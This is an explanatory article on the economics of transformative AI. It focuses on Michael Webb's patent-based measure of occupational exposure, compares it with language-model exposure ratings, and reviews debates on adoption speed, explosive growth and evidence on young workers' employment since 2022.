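# Economists working on transformative AI: Michael Webb's measure of job exposure and the case for the career

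## Who Michael Webb is, and why automating tasks need not destroy jobs

The economics of transformative AI studies how advanced artificial intelligence will affect employment, wages and growth. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the definition depends on the size of the effect, a very capable system doesn't qualify if few firms use it. Governments have begun to hire for this work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* sets out plans for a team of economists and civil servants, chaired by the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, to study AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth.

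Michael Webb began a PhD in economics at Stanford in 2014 and decided at the start that AI was the most important thing he could study, so he focused all of his research on it. He told the story in *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social effect. During the doctorate he also worked for several years as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he took part in a confidential exercise to forecast what AI would be able to do and when. One test case was writing an undergraduate essay on the philosopher Michel Foucault. In 2017 everyone he asked at DeepMind expected AI to manage this around the 2040s. A few years later Webb gave his own old essay title to a version of GPT-3, an early large language model, and it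 wrote a decent essay.

His best-known work on AI is Webb (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, last revised in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. It compares patents with job descriptions to estimate each job's exposure, meaning how far a technology can perform the job's tasks. Exposure does not indicate whether the job will grow or shrink. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI helped fund the work.

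Webb then joined the British government as a senior aide to Rishi Sunak, working on issues from the economic response to COVID to AI policy and visas for skilled workers. He worked on national strategies for AI, quantum technology and space, among others, and noticed that the same obstacle came up in nearly all of them, a shortage of people with the right expertise. He thought universities could not supply those people quickly. He said Cambridge's course on natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, had fifteen places a year and used a textbook from 2008. So he left government to start Quantum Leap, a venture to train experts much faster, beginning with AI and AI safety.

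Little is public about what came of it. An undated job listing on Built In, *Learning Engineer*, describes Quantum Leap as a four-person company founded in 2024, whose first programmes will cover language models and AI safety. The listing does not name Webb, so it is weak evidence of how he has spent his time since the interview.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Webb's paper is based on a task model, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and machines take over individual tasks rather than whole jobs. A firm makes its product by combining the work of several occupations, each of which combines several tasks. For each task, the firm uses a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

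A newspaper, for instance, combines the work of reporters, editors and people who sell advertising. A reporter finds sources, interviews them, transcribes the recordings and writes the story. Once software can transcribe an hour of tape for less than the reporter's time costs, the publisher uses software for that task. The reporter still has a job, but with one fewer task. The total number of reporters may still rise or fall, because automation has two opposing effects on it.

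The first is the displacement effect. When a machine takes over a task, each unit of output needs less human labour, so if the newspaper prints the same number of stories, it needs fewer reporters. The second is the productivity effect, which works in the opposite direction. Automation makes the product cheaper, people buy more of it, and the extra output needs extra workers for the tasks that people still do. If a machine does every task in a job, though, no increase in sales will create work for people in that job.

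Which effect wins depends heavily on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. An invented example shows how much. Suppose that automation halves the labour in each unit of some product and that the price falls by 30 per cent. (That would happen if wages made up 60 per cent of the product's cost, the machine cost next to nothing, and competition forced the firm to pass on the whole saving.) Employment relative to its old level is then

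0.5 × 0.7^(−elasticity)

where the first factor is the displacement effect and the second is the growth in output.

| Elasticity of demand | Output, old level = 1 | Employment, old level = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 60 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 71 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 102 |

The break-even point is an elasticity of about 1.94. At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend as much on the product as before, but employment still falls because the price drops by less than the labour needed per unit, so a larger share of that spending goes to costs other than wages. The result also depends on how much of the saving reaches the buyer. If a firm has few rivals and cuts its price by only 10 per cent, even an elasticity of 2 raises output by only 23 per cent, and employment falls to 62 per cent of its original level. Employment in two equally exposed jobs can therefore move in opposite directions because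 their employers face different customers or different competition.

Webb makes the same point with two cases in his conversation with Rodriguez and colleagues. If AI lets each salesperson bring in £50,000 of sales instead of £10,000, he expects most chief executives to keep the sales force and take five times the revenue. If AI makes nurses in a care home twice as productive, at least some owners will dismiss half the nurses and leave the quality of care where it was. The nursing case seems to be one of too few buyers, since the number of residents does not double when care becomes cheaper to provide.

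In the sales case, one firm can sell five times as much by taking customers from its rivals. But if every rival buys the same software, the firms cannot all sell that much, because their customers do not have five times as much to spend.

Managers also have some choice in how automation affects jobs. Webb recalls a British study from the 1980s that compared hotels in Britain and Germany. British managers used computers to get the same service from less skilled staff, while German managers kept their staff and offered guests better service.

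The paper treats a related problem inside the firm. There, Webb simulates what happens when machines take over some of the tasks in one occupation, on the assumption that tasks complement each other, so that cheap machine work on one task makes human work on the rest more valuable. A parameter, ρ, sets how easily the firm can use one occupation's work in place of another's. The elasticity of substitution between occupations is 1/(1 − ρ): at ρ = 0 it is 1, and at ρ = 0.5 it is 2. In the simulation, demand for workers in the partly automated occupation rises once ρ is above 0.5. Automation has made that occupation's work cheaper, and a firm that can easily rearrange its work buys more of it. A firm that needs its occupations in nearly fixed proportions has no use for more, and keeps the saving by employing fewer people. (This elasticity describes firms choosing between kinds of work, whereas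 the one in the table describes customers. Both thresholds fall near 2 by accident.)

This implies that the gain comes partly from other occupations. A job that machines cannot do may still lose workers because the work of a competing job has become cheaper.

### Where the money goes

Total employment need not fall even when an occupation shrinks. Webb asks listeners to imagine that full automation of farming, food processing and haulage cuts a household's monthly grocery bill from £400 to £50. The farm and factory workers lose their jobs, but every household has £350 a month to spend on something else, perhaps restaurant meals or a therapist, and those services need people. If households all try to rent better flats, rents rise and the money goes to landlords, who then spend it.

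Farms provided 90 per cent of American jobs in 1790 and provide 1.7 per cent now, by Webb's figures, yet the country did not end up with mass unemployment. People eat only so much more when food gets cheaper, so growing demand for food could not save the farm jobs. The new work appeared outside farming. But the change took well over a century, so the example is less reassuring about a faster one.

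### Cash machines and bank tellers

The bank teller is the usual example for a single occupation. America got its first cash machine in 1969, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019). Webb takes the rest of the story from the economist James Bessen. Cash machines reduced how many staff each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks competed to open them in smaller towns. In Webb's telling, enough new branches opened that total branch employment rose despite the smaller staff at each one, and the staff moved from handing out cash to more valuable services.

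The numbers support a weaker version of this. Cash machines did not wipe out tellers, but it is harder to credit them with creating teller jobs. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives just under 300,000 teller jobs in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. But Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, dates the wide spread of the machines to the 1980s and describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both accounts are right, most of the growth came before the machines were common. Banks also opened branches because of deregulation, according to Oks (2026) in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, so it is difficult to say how many of the new branches were due to lower running costs.

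The number of American tellers has fallen since 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts it at 339,200 in 2025, more than two-fifths below the Ford School's figure for 2010, and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. Schickling and Oks both blame mobile banking. Cash machines took over only one task inside the branch, whereas banking apps removed the reason to go there. On Schickling's figures, the share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. In the terms of the task model, teller jobs survived the cash machine because banks wanted more branches, and mobile banking then took away that demand.

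Schickling concludes that AI is still in its cash-machine phase, helping with tasks but leaving the structure of work mostly unchanged, and that fears of widespread job loss are probably overblown. The analogy is good, but it is less reassuring than he thinks. In 2005, teller numbers had been stable for decades and gave no sign of the decline that followed.

An occupation can also shrink without mass dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year, all of them to replace people who retire or move to other work, so banks can cut numbers by leaving some of those posts empty. Economists call this reduction in hiring adjustment at the entry margin. Webb saw the same pattern in British manufacturing between roughly 1990 and 2010. Quoting from memory, he said the number of 25-year-old workers fell by 90 per cent while the number of 55-year-olds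 rose. He regards this kind of decline as normal and fairly gentle. The bad cases are older workers in towns with one large employer, who often take a lasting pay cut of around 25 per cent after a plant closes.

### Why the theory needs data

Research on AI has started to find both effects. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used universities' past hiring links with firms to separate the effect of AI from other reasons firms grow or shrink. Demand for workers fell in exposed occupations, but firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more, and the overall effect on employment was modest. *Payrolls to Prompts*, a 2026 study of firms' spending, found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI. A cost gap that large leads to strong displacement and could also allow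 large price cuts. The study leaves the total effect on jobs open, because demand for people who deploy and maintain AI systems could grow faster than firms replace other workers.

A list of the tasks that AI can do is not enough to tell whether a job will shrink. That also depends on how much of the saving reaches customers, how much more they buy as a result, and which tasks are left for people. Economists cannot work out any of these from theory alone. Webb therefore measured exposure first, and then looked at what had happened to the jobs most exposed to earlier machines.

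## How Webb scores a job's exposure to AI from patents

To measure exposure, a researcher has to decide which tasks a technology can perform. Some economists had asked experts and others had used their own judgment, but Webb used patents. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that an inventor who files a patent has already worked out what is worth automating and has paid perhaps $10,000 to $20,000 to protect the idea. He therefore treats the whole stock of patents as forecasts from specialists with money at stake. Inventors usually file before firms adopt the technology, so patents give early evidence of which tasks may be automated. Patents also exist for older inventions, so Webb could try the method on robots and ordinary software, whose effects on jobs have had time to appear.

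Patents are weaker evidence than this suggests. A patent shows that someone wanted legal protection for a machine, but the machine may work badly or never find a buyer. Patent counts also measure how much effort inventors put into a problem, which may differ from how well they solved it. An excellent program that takes over a task could result in only one patent, while a hard problem could lead to hundreds. Webb stresses that his score does not measure adoption and calls it a leading indicator.

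### From patent titles to a job's score

The procedure starts with a keyword search. In a May 2019 draft of the paper, Webb counts a patent as AI if its title or abstract contains "neural network", "deep learning", "reinforcement learning", "supervised learning", "unsupervised learning" or "generative model". A patent counts as a robot patent if its title or abstract contains "robot". The search found 16,485 AI patents, compared with about 114,000 for robots and 1.37 million for software.

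Webb then keeps only the titles, because a title tends to name the purpose of an invention and the rest of the document is full of technical detail. A program that analyses grammar picks out each verb and its direct object. For example, it extracts the pair (diagnose, allergy) from "A method for diagnosing food allergy". Many titles contain no such pair, and the AI patents produced only 8,264 pairs.

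Job descriptions tend to use general nouns where patents may use specific ones, so matching only identical nouns would miss a lot of overlap. Webb therefore groups the nouns with WordNet, a Princeton database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of concepts. An economist is a kind of social scientist, who is a kind of scientist, who is a kind of person, so at the level of "person", (recognise, economist) becomes (recognise, person). Narrower groups would preserve more meaning, but they would exclude many nouns in the job descriptions that are too general to fit any of them. Webb uses the third level of the hierarchy, and got similar results at the second, fourth and fifth.

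Each grouped pair's score is its share of all the pairs in AI patent titles. If pairs like (diagnose, condition) make up 0.1 per cent of the total, their score is 0.1 per cent.

Webb takes his information about jobs from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists each occupation's tasks. The same program extracts pairs from the task descriptions, 20 to 40 for most occupations. Each pair gets the score of the matching pair in the patents, or zero if there is no match. To save computing time, Webb keeps only the most common patent pairs, which make up 80 per cent of the total, so a pair can score zero even when a few relevant patents exist.

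An occupation's exposure is the average score of its pairs, with more weight on pairs from tasks that matter more in the job. In symbols:

Exposure = Σₖ (wₖ × sₖ) / Σₖ (wₖ × nₖ)

Here k runs over the tasks in the job, wₖ is the weight of task k, sₖ is the sum of the scores of its pairs, and nₖ is the number of those pairs. The weights come from O*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is.

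Webb's example is the precision agriculture technician, who uses sensors and satellite data to help farmers manage their fields. The draft lists six of the job's 22 tasks.

| Task, shortened | Weight | Pairs | Sum of pair scores (%) | Weight × sum | Weight × pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan soil sampling | 0.050 | 3 | 0.368 | 0.0184 | 0.150 |
| Keep records | 0.049 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.049 |
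| Analyse geospatial data | 0.048 | 2 | 1.306 | 0.0627 | 0.096 |
| Reduce environmental harm | 0.048 | 2 | 0.151 | 0.0072 | 0.096 |
| Install and maintain sensors | 0.045 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.045 |
| Find areas that need pesticide | 0.038 | 3 | 1.205 | 0.0458 | 0.114 |
| Total | | 12 | | 0.1341 | 0.550 |

Dividing 0.1341 by 0.550 gives a score of about 0.24 per cent. Scores in Webb's plot of all occupations range from zero to roughly 0.2 per cent, so including the sixteen tasks left out of the example would probably lower the job's score.

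The example also shows how crude the matching is. The highest-scoring pair, (determine, implication), scores 0.837 per cent and could describe part of almost any professional job. The pairs (identify, site) and (identify, area) have identical scores, presumably because WordNet puts both nouns in the same group.

### The backtests on robots and software

If the method works, occupations that scored high for robots or software should have done worse than others once firms adopted those technologies. Webb checked this for 1980 to 2010, comparing occupations within the same industry so that the decline of a whole industry, such as textiles, would not count as evidence of automation. The table gives the difference between an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th.

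| Technology | Share of employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9–18% lower | 8–14% lower |
| Software | 7–11% lower | 2–6% lower |

The ranges cover regressions with different controls. One control is how easily firms could move the work abroad, since a factory job might be lost to a foreign supplier rather than a robot. Others are education and the initial wage, because demand was shifting towards graduates and away from middle-paid jobs during these decades for several reasons.

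Even so, Webb does not claim that the machines caused the falls. Occupations were not exposed to robots at random. Inventors may have targeted jobs that were already expensive or troublesome for employers, and that might have shrunk anyway. Unions also lost ground over the same period, which may have affected highly exposed production workers more than office staff in the same industry.

The employment result is also about shares of total employment. If total employment grows by 40 per cent, an occupation whose share falls by a tenth still has 26 per cent more workers. The backtests are decent evidence that exposed jobs declined relative to other jobs, but they can't show whether automation reduced the total amount of work.

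### What the scores show for AI

The jobs most exposed to AI in Webb's paper include clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators and dispatchers. The least exposed include animal caretakers, food preparation workers, mail carriers, college teachers and performers.

This fits what machine learning could do in the 2010s. In the May 2019 draft, Webb argues that machine learning needs plenty of recorded data, a goal that a computer can score, and some way to act on the world. A power plant has sensor logs, measurable efficiency and electronic controls. A teacher's conversation with a student usually goes unrecorded, and it is hard to score how well it went.

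Exposure to robots is highest in low-paid jobs, and exposure to software is highest in middle-paid jobs. Exposure to AI rises with pay until about the 90th percentile and then drops, and chief executives have low AI scores. More educated workers are more exposed to AI than less educated ones, and older workers are more exposed than young ones, partly because many of the exposed jobs require long training or experience. In the draft, average exposure peaks at around age 40. Men are more exposed than women to all three technologies.

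Webb projects from this pattern that AI will reduce wage inequality. He measures inequality by the 90:10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th. The ratio would fall by 4 per cent if AI lowers wages in exposed jobs as much as software did, and by 9 per cent if it lowers them as much as robots did. A ratio of 5, for instance, would drop to 4.8 or 4.55. He expects no effect on the top 1 per cent.

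Webb says openly that the projection depends on a strong assumption, that AI will replace work in exposed jobs as the earlier machines did. The exposure score does not measure whether it will. Astronomers score high, for example, and Webb thinks the likely reason is that AI is a useful tool for them. If that were true of most well-paid exposed jobs, AI would raise their wages and the same scores would predict more inequality. Webb also says in the interview with Rodriguez and colleagues that doctors, lawyers and accountants have powerful professional bodies that can keep AI out of their work and protect their pay. The 4 and 9 per cent figures are therefore better read as what would happen if the assumption held than as a forecast, and they cover only wages, not any profits that AI brings to firms' owners.

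### Elevators, lawyers and language models

Some individual scores are plainly wrong. Elevator installers came out as highly exposed to AI because descriptions of their work mention "cars", meaning elevator cabins, and the word also matches patents about motor vehicles. Errors like this matter less in an average over hundreds of jobs, and Webb considers broad patterns more reliable than the score of any one occupation.

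As a check on the method, the May 2019 draft compares Webb's scores for lawyers' work with a study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who had interviewed lawyers and computer scientists and used law firms' invoices to see how lawyers spend their time. They rated the likely effect of automation on each kind of legal work as light, moderate or strong. Webb's scores agreed with their ratings for 95 per cent of the hours compared, but a method that labelled everything "light" would have agreed for 64 per cent. The comparison also left out document review, the only work that Remus and Levy rated "strong". Webb's method gives the pair (review, document) a score of zero. There were AI patents for document review, but their titles used phrases such as "providing electronic discovery", which the program could not match.

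Only one category of a lawyer's work, legal analysis and strategy, gets any score. Averaged over all the pairs in the job without task weights, a lawyer's exposure is about 0.03 per cent, an eighth of the figure for the six farm tasks. Yet in the 2023 interview Webb names lawyers and accountants as examples of well-paid people who are exposed. His claim about lawyers is sensible for GPT-4, but his patent scores don't support it.

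The difference comes largely from timing, because the draft used a patent database from October 2017. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that inventors had filed few patents on text by then because they hadn't yet seen anything like GPT-4, and that large language models felt to him completely different from the AI of 2018. His scores therefore reflect what people expected from an earlier kind of machine learning, and are a poor guide to which jobs a chatbot can help with.

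### Ratings made for language models

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) measured exposure to language models. They also began with O*NET, but used direct judgments instead of patents. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Raters put each task in one of three groups: not exposed, exposed to a chatbot on its own, or exposed only with extra software built around the model. The raters were the researchers, people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4.

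The main score gives tasks that need extra software half the weight of tasks a chatbot can speed up alone. By that count, about 19 per cent of American workers have jobs in which at least half the tasks are exposed. The later published version of *GPTs are GPTs* reports that 1.8 per cent of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by simple chatbots, rising to just over 46 per cent when current and likely future software is included.

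Human raters in the study by Eloundou and colleagues put survey researchers, writers, interpreters and public relations specialists among the most exposed jobs, but none of these appear among Webb's most exposed. The industry rankings differ even more. Webb's draft ranks utilities, agriculture and manufacturing highest, while Eloundou and colleagues find low exposure in agriculture and manufacturing and high exposure in industries that process information.

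In the interview, Webb emphasises what the two measures share, calling their relation to pay "basically exactly the same". The data of Eloundou and colleagues also show exposure rising with wages. Their figures on training look similar, with the share of workers who have more than half their tasks exposed rising from zero in jobs that need the least preparation to 34.5 per cent in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, then falling to 26.5 per cent in those that need the most. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, likewise finds that well-paid and highly skilled occupations rank as most exposed across different measures.

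But the agreement holds only for averages. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared the scores job by job across 773 occupations and found a correlation of −0.03 between Webb's measure and that of Eloundou and colleagues, so a job's place in one ranking is almost no guide to its place in the other. Both measures can still rise with pay because different well-paid jobs may raise each average, such as chemical engineers in Webb's and mathematicians in the other. The matching wage curves are therefore much weaker confirmation than Webb suggests.

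Eloundou and colleagues had already compared their scores with several older ones in a single regression. A 50-point increase on Webb's 100-point AI scale predicted an increase of only about 0.04 in a job's GPT-4-rated exposure, which runs from 0 to 1. The same increase on his robot scale predicted a decrease of 0.19. The robot score is therefore the most informative of Webb's three scores about language models, because it identifies the physical work that they can't do.

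Rai also found that the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues correlate at 0.86 with another popular index, AIOE, which links AI applications to the abilities that each job requires. Both largely track how much thinking a job involves, whereas Webb's score hardly does. For language models that is partly what one should expect, since their work is mostly cognitive. The trouble comes when an economist uses such a score to explain changes in employment or wages, because anything else that affects office work will look like an effect of AI. Rai finds that Webb's score does not have this problem, but adds that its validity as a measure of AI exposure remains untested. (The backtests covered only robots and software.)

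Economists often deal with such doubts by using several measures. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study by David Autor and others, used Webb's score beside two that make different assumptions about what AI can do. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts extra weight on the labour market results in its *AI and Jobs* (2025) because they were consistent across five measures. How much weight they deserve depends on how different the measures are, since two scores that correlate at 0.86 provide nearly the same check.

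Another weakness of measures that use an AI model as the rater is that the results depend on the model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14 to 51 per cent, and the models' rankings of jobs barely correlated. The choice of model even changed the study's economic estimates for American counties, from a significant negative effect with one rater to an insignificant positive one with another. Webb's method gives the same result each time someone runs it on the same patents, but that consistency doesn't help if the patents cover the wrong technology.

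In March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, introduced a measure it calls observed exposure. According to Cottrill Research's *New Measures for Examining AI’s Impact on Labor Markets*, the company starts with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues judged a language model could speed up, then uses its own data to see which of them people are already automating at work. This comes closer to measuring adoption than patents or ratings do. But Anthropic's data cover only the use of its own products, and the measure leaves out any task that the 2023 raters wrongly judged a language model couldn't speed up, even if people now often give it to an AI. The measure also covers only language models, so it would miss a power plant that runs on the kind of machine learning in Webb's patents.

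## How fast AI will change the economy, and what economic models add

An exposure score doesn't show when firms will adopt AI. A machine may be able to do a task for decades before most firms use it, and the pace of adoption affects how hard the change is on workers. Webb has linked American census records across two centuries of decline in farming. He found that the share of people working on farms only rose within each generation. Farm jobs disappeared because fewer people in each new generation took them. If firms adopt AI in five years instead of a hundred, there won't be time for the change to happen across generations, and many people will have to change occupation in mid-career.

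In the forecast he gave Rodriguez and colleagues in August 2023, Webb expected far more from AI than most academic economists did, but he doubted predictions of explosive growth, in which output grows by 30 per cent a year or more.

### Why electricity and computers took decades

Webb's starting point is that even the most important inventions have spread slowly through firms and households, a process economists call diffusion. Economists usually date the arrival of electricity to 1894 and of information technology to 1971. Each then took about 30 years to reach half adoption, along almost identical curves. Computers and software made up almost none of America's capital stock in 1970, about 2 per cent in 1990 and only 8 per cent in 2000.

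Part of the delay came from having to change the factories as well as their source of power. Steam-powered factories were tall buildings, often in city centres. Electric motors let owners put each machine where they wanted it, which made a large single-storey factory the better design. But owners had little reason to abandon a steam factory that still made money and had not yet paid for itself.

The telephone company AT&T took even longer. By Webb's account, an automatic exchange existed in 1892, yet the number of human operators kept rising until 1920, when AT&T was the largest employer in the country. The last manual exchange closed around 1980, some 90 years after the invention. AT&T had to pay a high fixed cost to convert each exchange. In a city the new equipment replaced a great many operators, but in a village it might replace one, so the company started with the cities and left the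 smallest places until last. (The 90 years is the time to full automation, so it isn't comparable with the 30 years to half adoption. Since the cities came first, machines were probably connecting most calls long before 1980.)

Fast progress in AI can itself delay adoption. Suppose a firm can pay £1 million for an AI system that saves £200,000 a year, and next year's version will cost the same and save £400,000. Over five years, a firm that buys now only breaks even. One that waits a year ends up £600,000 ahead, and one that buys both versions loses £200,000.

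Webb also expects the professions to resist AI. He recalls that doctors resisted video consultations for years, until COVID left them no alternative. Companies are also liable for their software's mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a bank that handles a million requests makes a thousand errors, any of which could end up in the news.

### Why language models could spread faster

Webb gives several reasons this history may be a poor guide. Early personal computers had few uses, and many people first bought one to run VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979. Earlier AI also had few uses, because developers had to collect new data for every application. But a language model can write marketing copy and computer code on the day of its release. Its developer has already paid the fixed cost of training it, so a one-person business can start using it for the price of a subscription, an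 option AT&T's village exchanges didn't have.

Language models may also make other software cheaper to replace. Many banks still run on code from the 1970s in COBOL, a language few programmers know. Webb had read of an Australian bank that spent more than a billion dollars on an upgrade, and he thought GPT-4 could already do much of the work of translating the old code.

These arguments are about how cheaply people can start using AI. They have little bearing on licensing, liability or the work of reorganising a company, so we would expect individuals to take up AI quickly and firms to change slowly, which is roughly what has happened. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of American workers had adopted AI about three years after ChatGPT's release. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues,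 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, reports that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

### The case for explosive growth

The argument for much faster growth concerns research more than everyday work. In rich countries, long-run growth depends on new ideas, and economists describe their growth with a simple equation:

growth rate of ideas = research productivity × research effort

Webb, Charles Jones and two other economists measured research productivity in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found that it is falling. Keeping growth at the same rate therefore takes more and more researchers, twice as many each time productivity halves.

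AI that does research could raise research effort far faster than universities can train scientists. If ideas grow at 2 per cent a year and AI multiplies effort by ten, growth jumps to 20 per cent. Researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner, so research productivity falls faster, and growth stays high only if effort keeps rising at least as quickly as productivity falls. People who expect explosive growth think effort can rise that quickly, because better technology and higher output would pay for more computers and better AI, which would do still more research.

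Webb contrasts his view with that of Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled this feedback. In 2021 Davidson gave a tentative 30 per cent chance that growth would exceed 30 per cent a year for at least ten years before 2100, according to *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay on a paper by Jones. Ten years at that rate would make the economy almost fourteen times larger.

Webb agrees that language models will greatly speed up research, but he objects that growth models treat an invention as if it raised output immediately, when people first have to adopt it. Adoption is a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of the whole process because AI doesn't speed it up. Rodriguez, answering as she thought Davidson would, said that reluctant workers eventually change their minds or retire. Webb replied that by then AI will have produced another twenty years of inventions, and some people will be reluctant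 to adopt each of those too. He admits that the argument could go on indefinitely, with him naming bottlenecks and Davidson dismissing them.

Webb's reply is weaker than it looks, because a fixed delay does not prevent explosive growth. If every invention takes 20 years to reach the economy and the stock of inventions grows by 30 per cent a year, output will start to grow at that rate 20 years later. Growth would face a lasting limit only if an economy could absorb a limited amount of change at once. Webb suggests such a limit elsewhere in the interview, where he says there isn't enough spare money or labour to re-equip every industry at the same time, because people still need food and flights in the meantime. That argument is better, but it would also weaken if AI and robots could do the re-equipping.

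The two men may also disagree less than the exchange suggests. Webb thinks it unlikely that growth of 30 per cent would continue indefinitely, while Davidson's 2021 estimate implied a 70 per cent chance that this century would not see even a decade of it. Webb also expects the world to be "quite unrecognisable" in the coming decades, and thinks GDP may miss much of the change.

Most academic economists were more sceptical than either of them. Webb describes a 2023 poll of leading economists in which almost all rejected a very large effect on GDP in the near future. Growth had slowed since the 1950s despite the computer, and they saw no reason to expect more from AI. Webb thought they had focused too much on AI's similarities to earlier technologies and too little on the differences.

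### Growth and jobs since 2022

So far, economy-wide figures are closer to the sceptics' forecast. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity, and that most of the recent rise in productivity growth began before generative AI spread. The clearest effects are on investment and prices. Spending on data centres has surged, and demand for memory chips and other inputs has pushed up overall inflation. Even so, the researchers think large, lasting productivity gains are likely, and they report that AI already appears to be speeding up research.

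Webb warned that economic statistics are "more of a rear-view mirror" and that a big change would show up in many other places first. He also doubts that anyone will ever measure AI's full effect, because nobody can observe the same economy without it. Both points are fair, but they make his forecast hard to refute, since he could attribute several more years of ordinary growth to either the slow diffusion of AI or a lag in the statistics. Payroll records are more useful here because they arrive monthly and show workers' ages.

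Brynjolfsson and colleagues used such records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations using Eloundou and colleagues' language-model ratings and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of jobs | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
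| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore at 89 per cent of its old level, compared with 110 per cent in other jobs. The first figure is 81 per cent of the second, which gives the study's headline gap of 19 per cent. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19 per cent of the exposed ones. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a less exposed job widens the gap by both lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in the others. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent.

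It is uncertain how much of the gap is due to AI. The gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them, which suggests that AI may play a part. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the work, adds that national surveys show smaller gaps and calls the results descriptive. Iscenko and Millet (2026) go further, arguing in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group that blaming AI is a misdiagnosis.

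Unemployment data partly support the doubters. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found none, whether they compared graduates with earlier years, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because graduates who settle for a different kind of job count as employed, even if AI kept them from getting the one they wanted.

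French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet employment at firms that use AI intensively is about what one would expect from the record of other firms, because fewer contracts are ending too. Hiring may therefore have fallen because fewer employees are leaving, which gives firms fewer posts to fill with or without AI.

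The Canadian evidence is weaker still. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI caused young people's trouble finding work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). The Bank of Canada did find that unemployment risk had risen in highly exposed occupations, but it measured the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The risk rose mainly because unemployed people took longer to find a job, rather than because more people lost one.

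### Older workers or new entrants?

Older workers are more exposed than young ones on Webb's patent scores, but he also expected firms to adjust by hiring fewer new workers. The American and French data fit the prediction about hiring much better. In the payroll records, experienced workers in exposed jobs show no gap comparable to that of the young, and the fall comes mainly from reduced hiring. Both predictions can be right, because an occupation full of older workers can be exposed while only its applicants lose out.

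The reason may differ from the one Webb gave, though. He described young people avoiding fields they see shrinking. If that were the main cause, employers should be short of recruits and starting pay should rise. Webb thinks something like this happened in radiology, where forecasts of automation may have put students off a job that still needed people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment has come through employment and hardly at all through base pay. They suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which students learn from textbooks, and worse at what people learn through experience. On that account, AI competes directly with beginners. Employment of experienced workers has grown in jobs that rely on practical knowledge. This explanation is less comforting than Webb's because beginners need those first jobs to gain experience.

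### How forecasts go wrong

A language model wrote the Foucault essay about two decades before Webb's DeepMind colleagues had confidently predicted one would. This left Webb unsure whether to expect progress to continue at its recent speed or to keep accelerating, and he settled on something in between.

Forecasts about the economy have erred in the opposite direction, by expecting change too soon. In 1963 the US labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, warned that computers would soon put masses of people out of work. Webb thinks people at the time were right about how much work computers could do, but the change took about 50 years. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a good reason to forecast what AI can do separately from when firms will use it.

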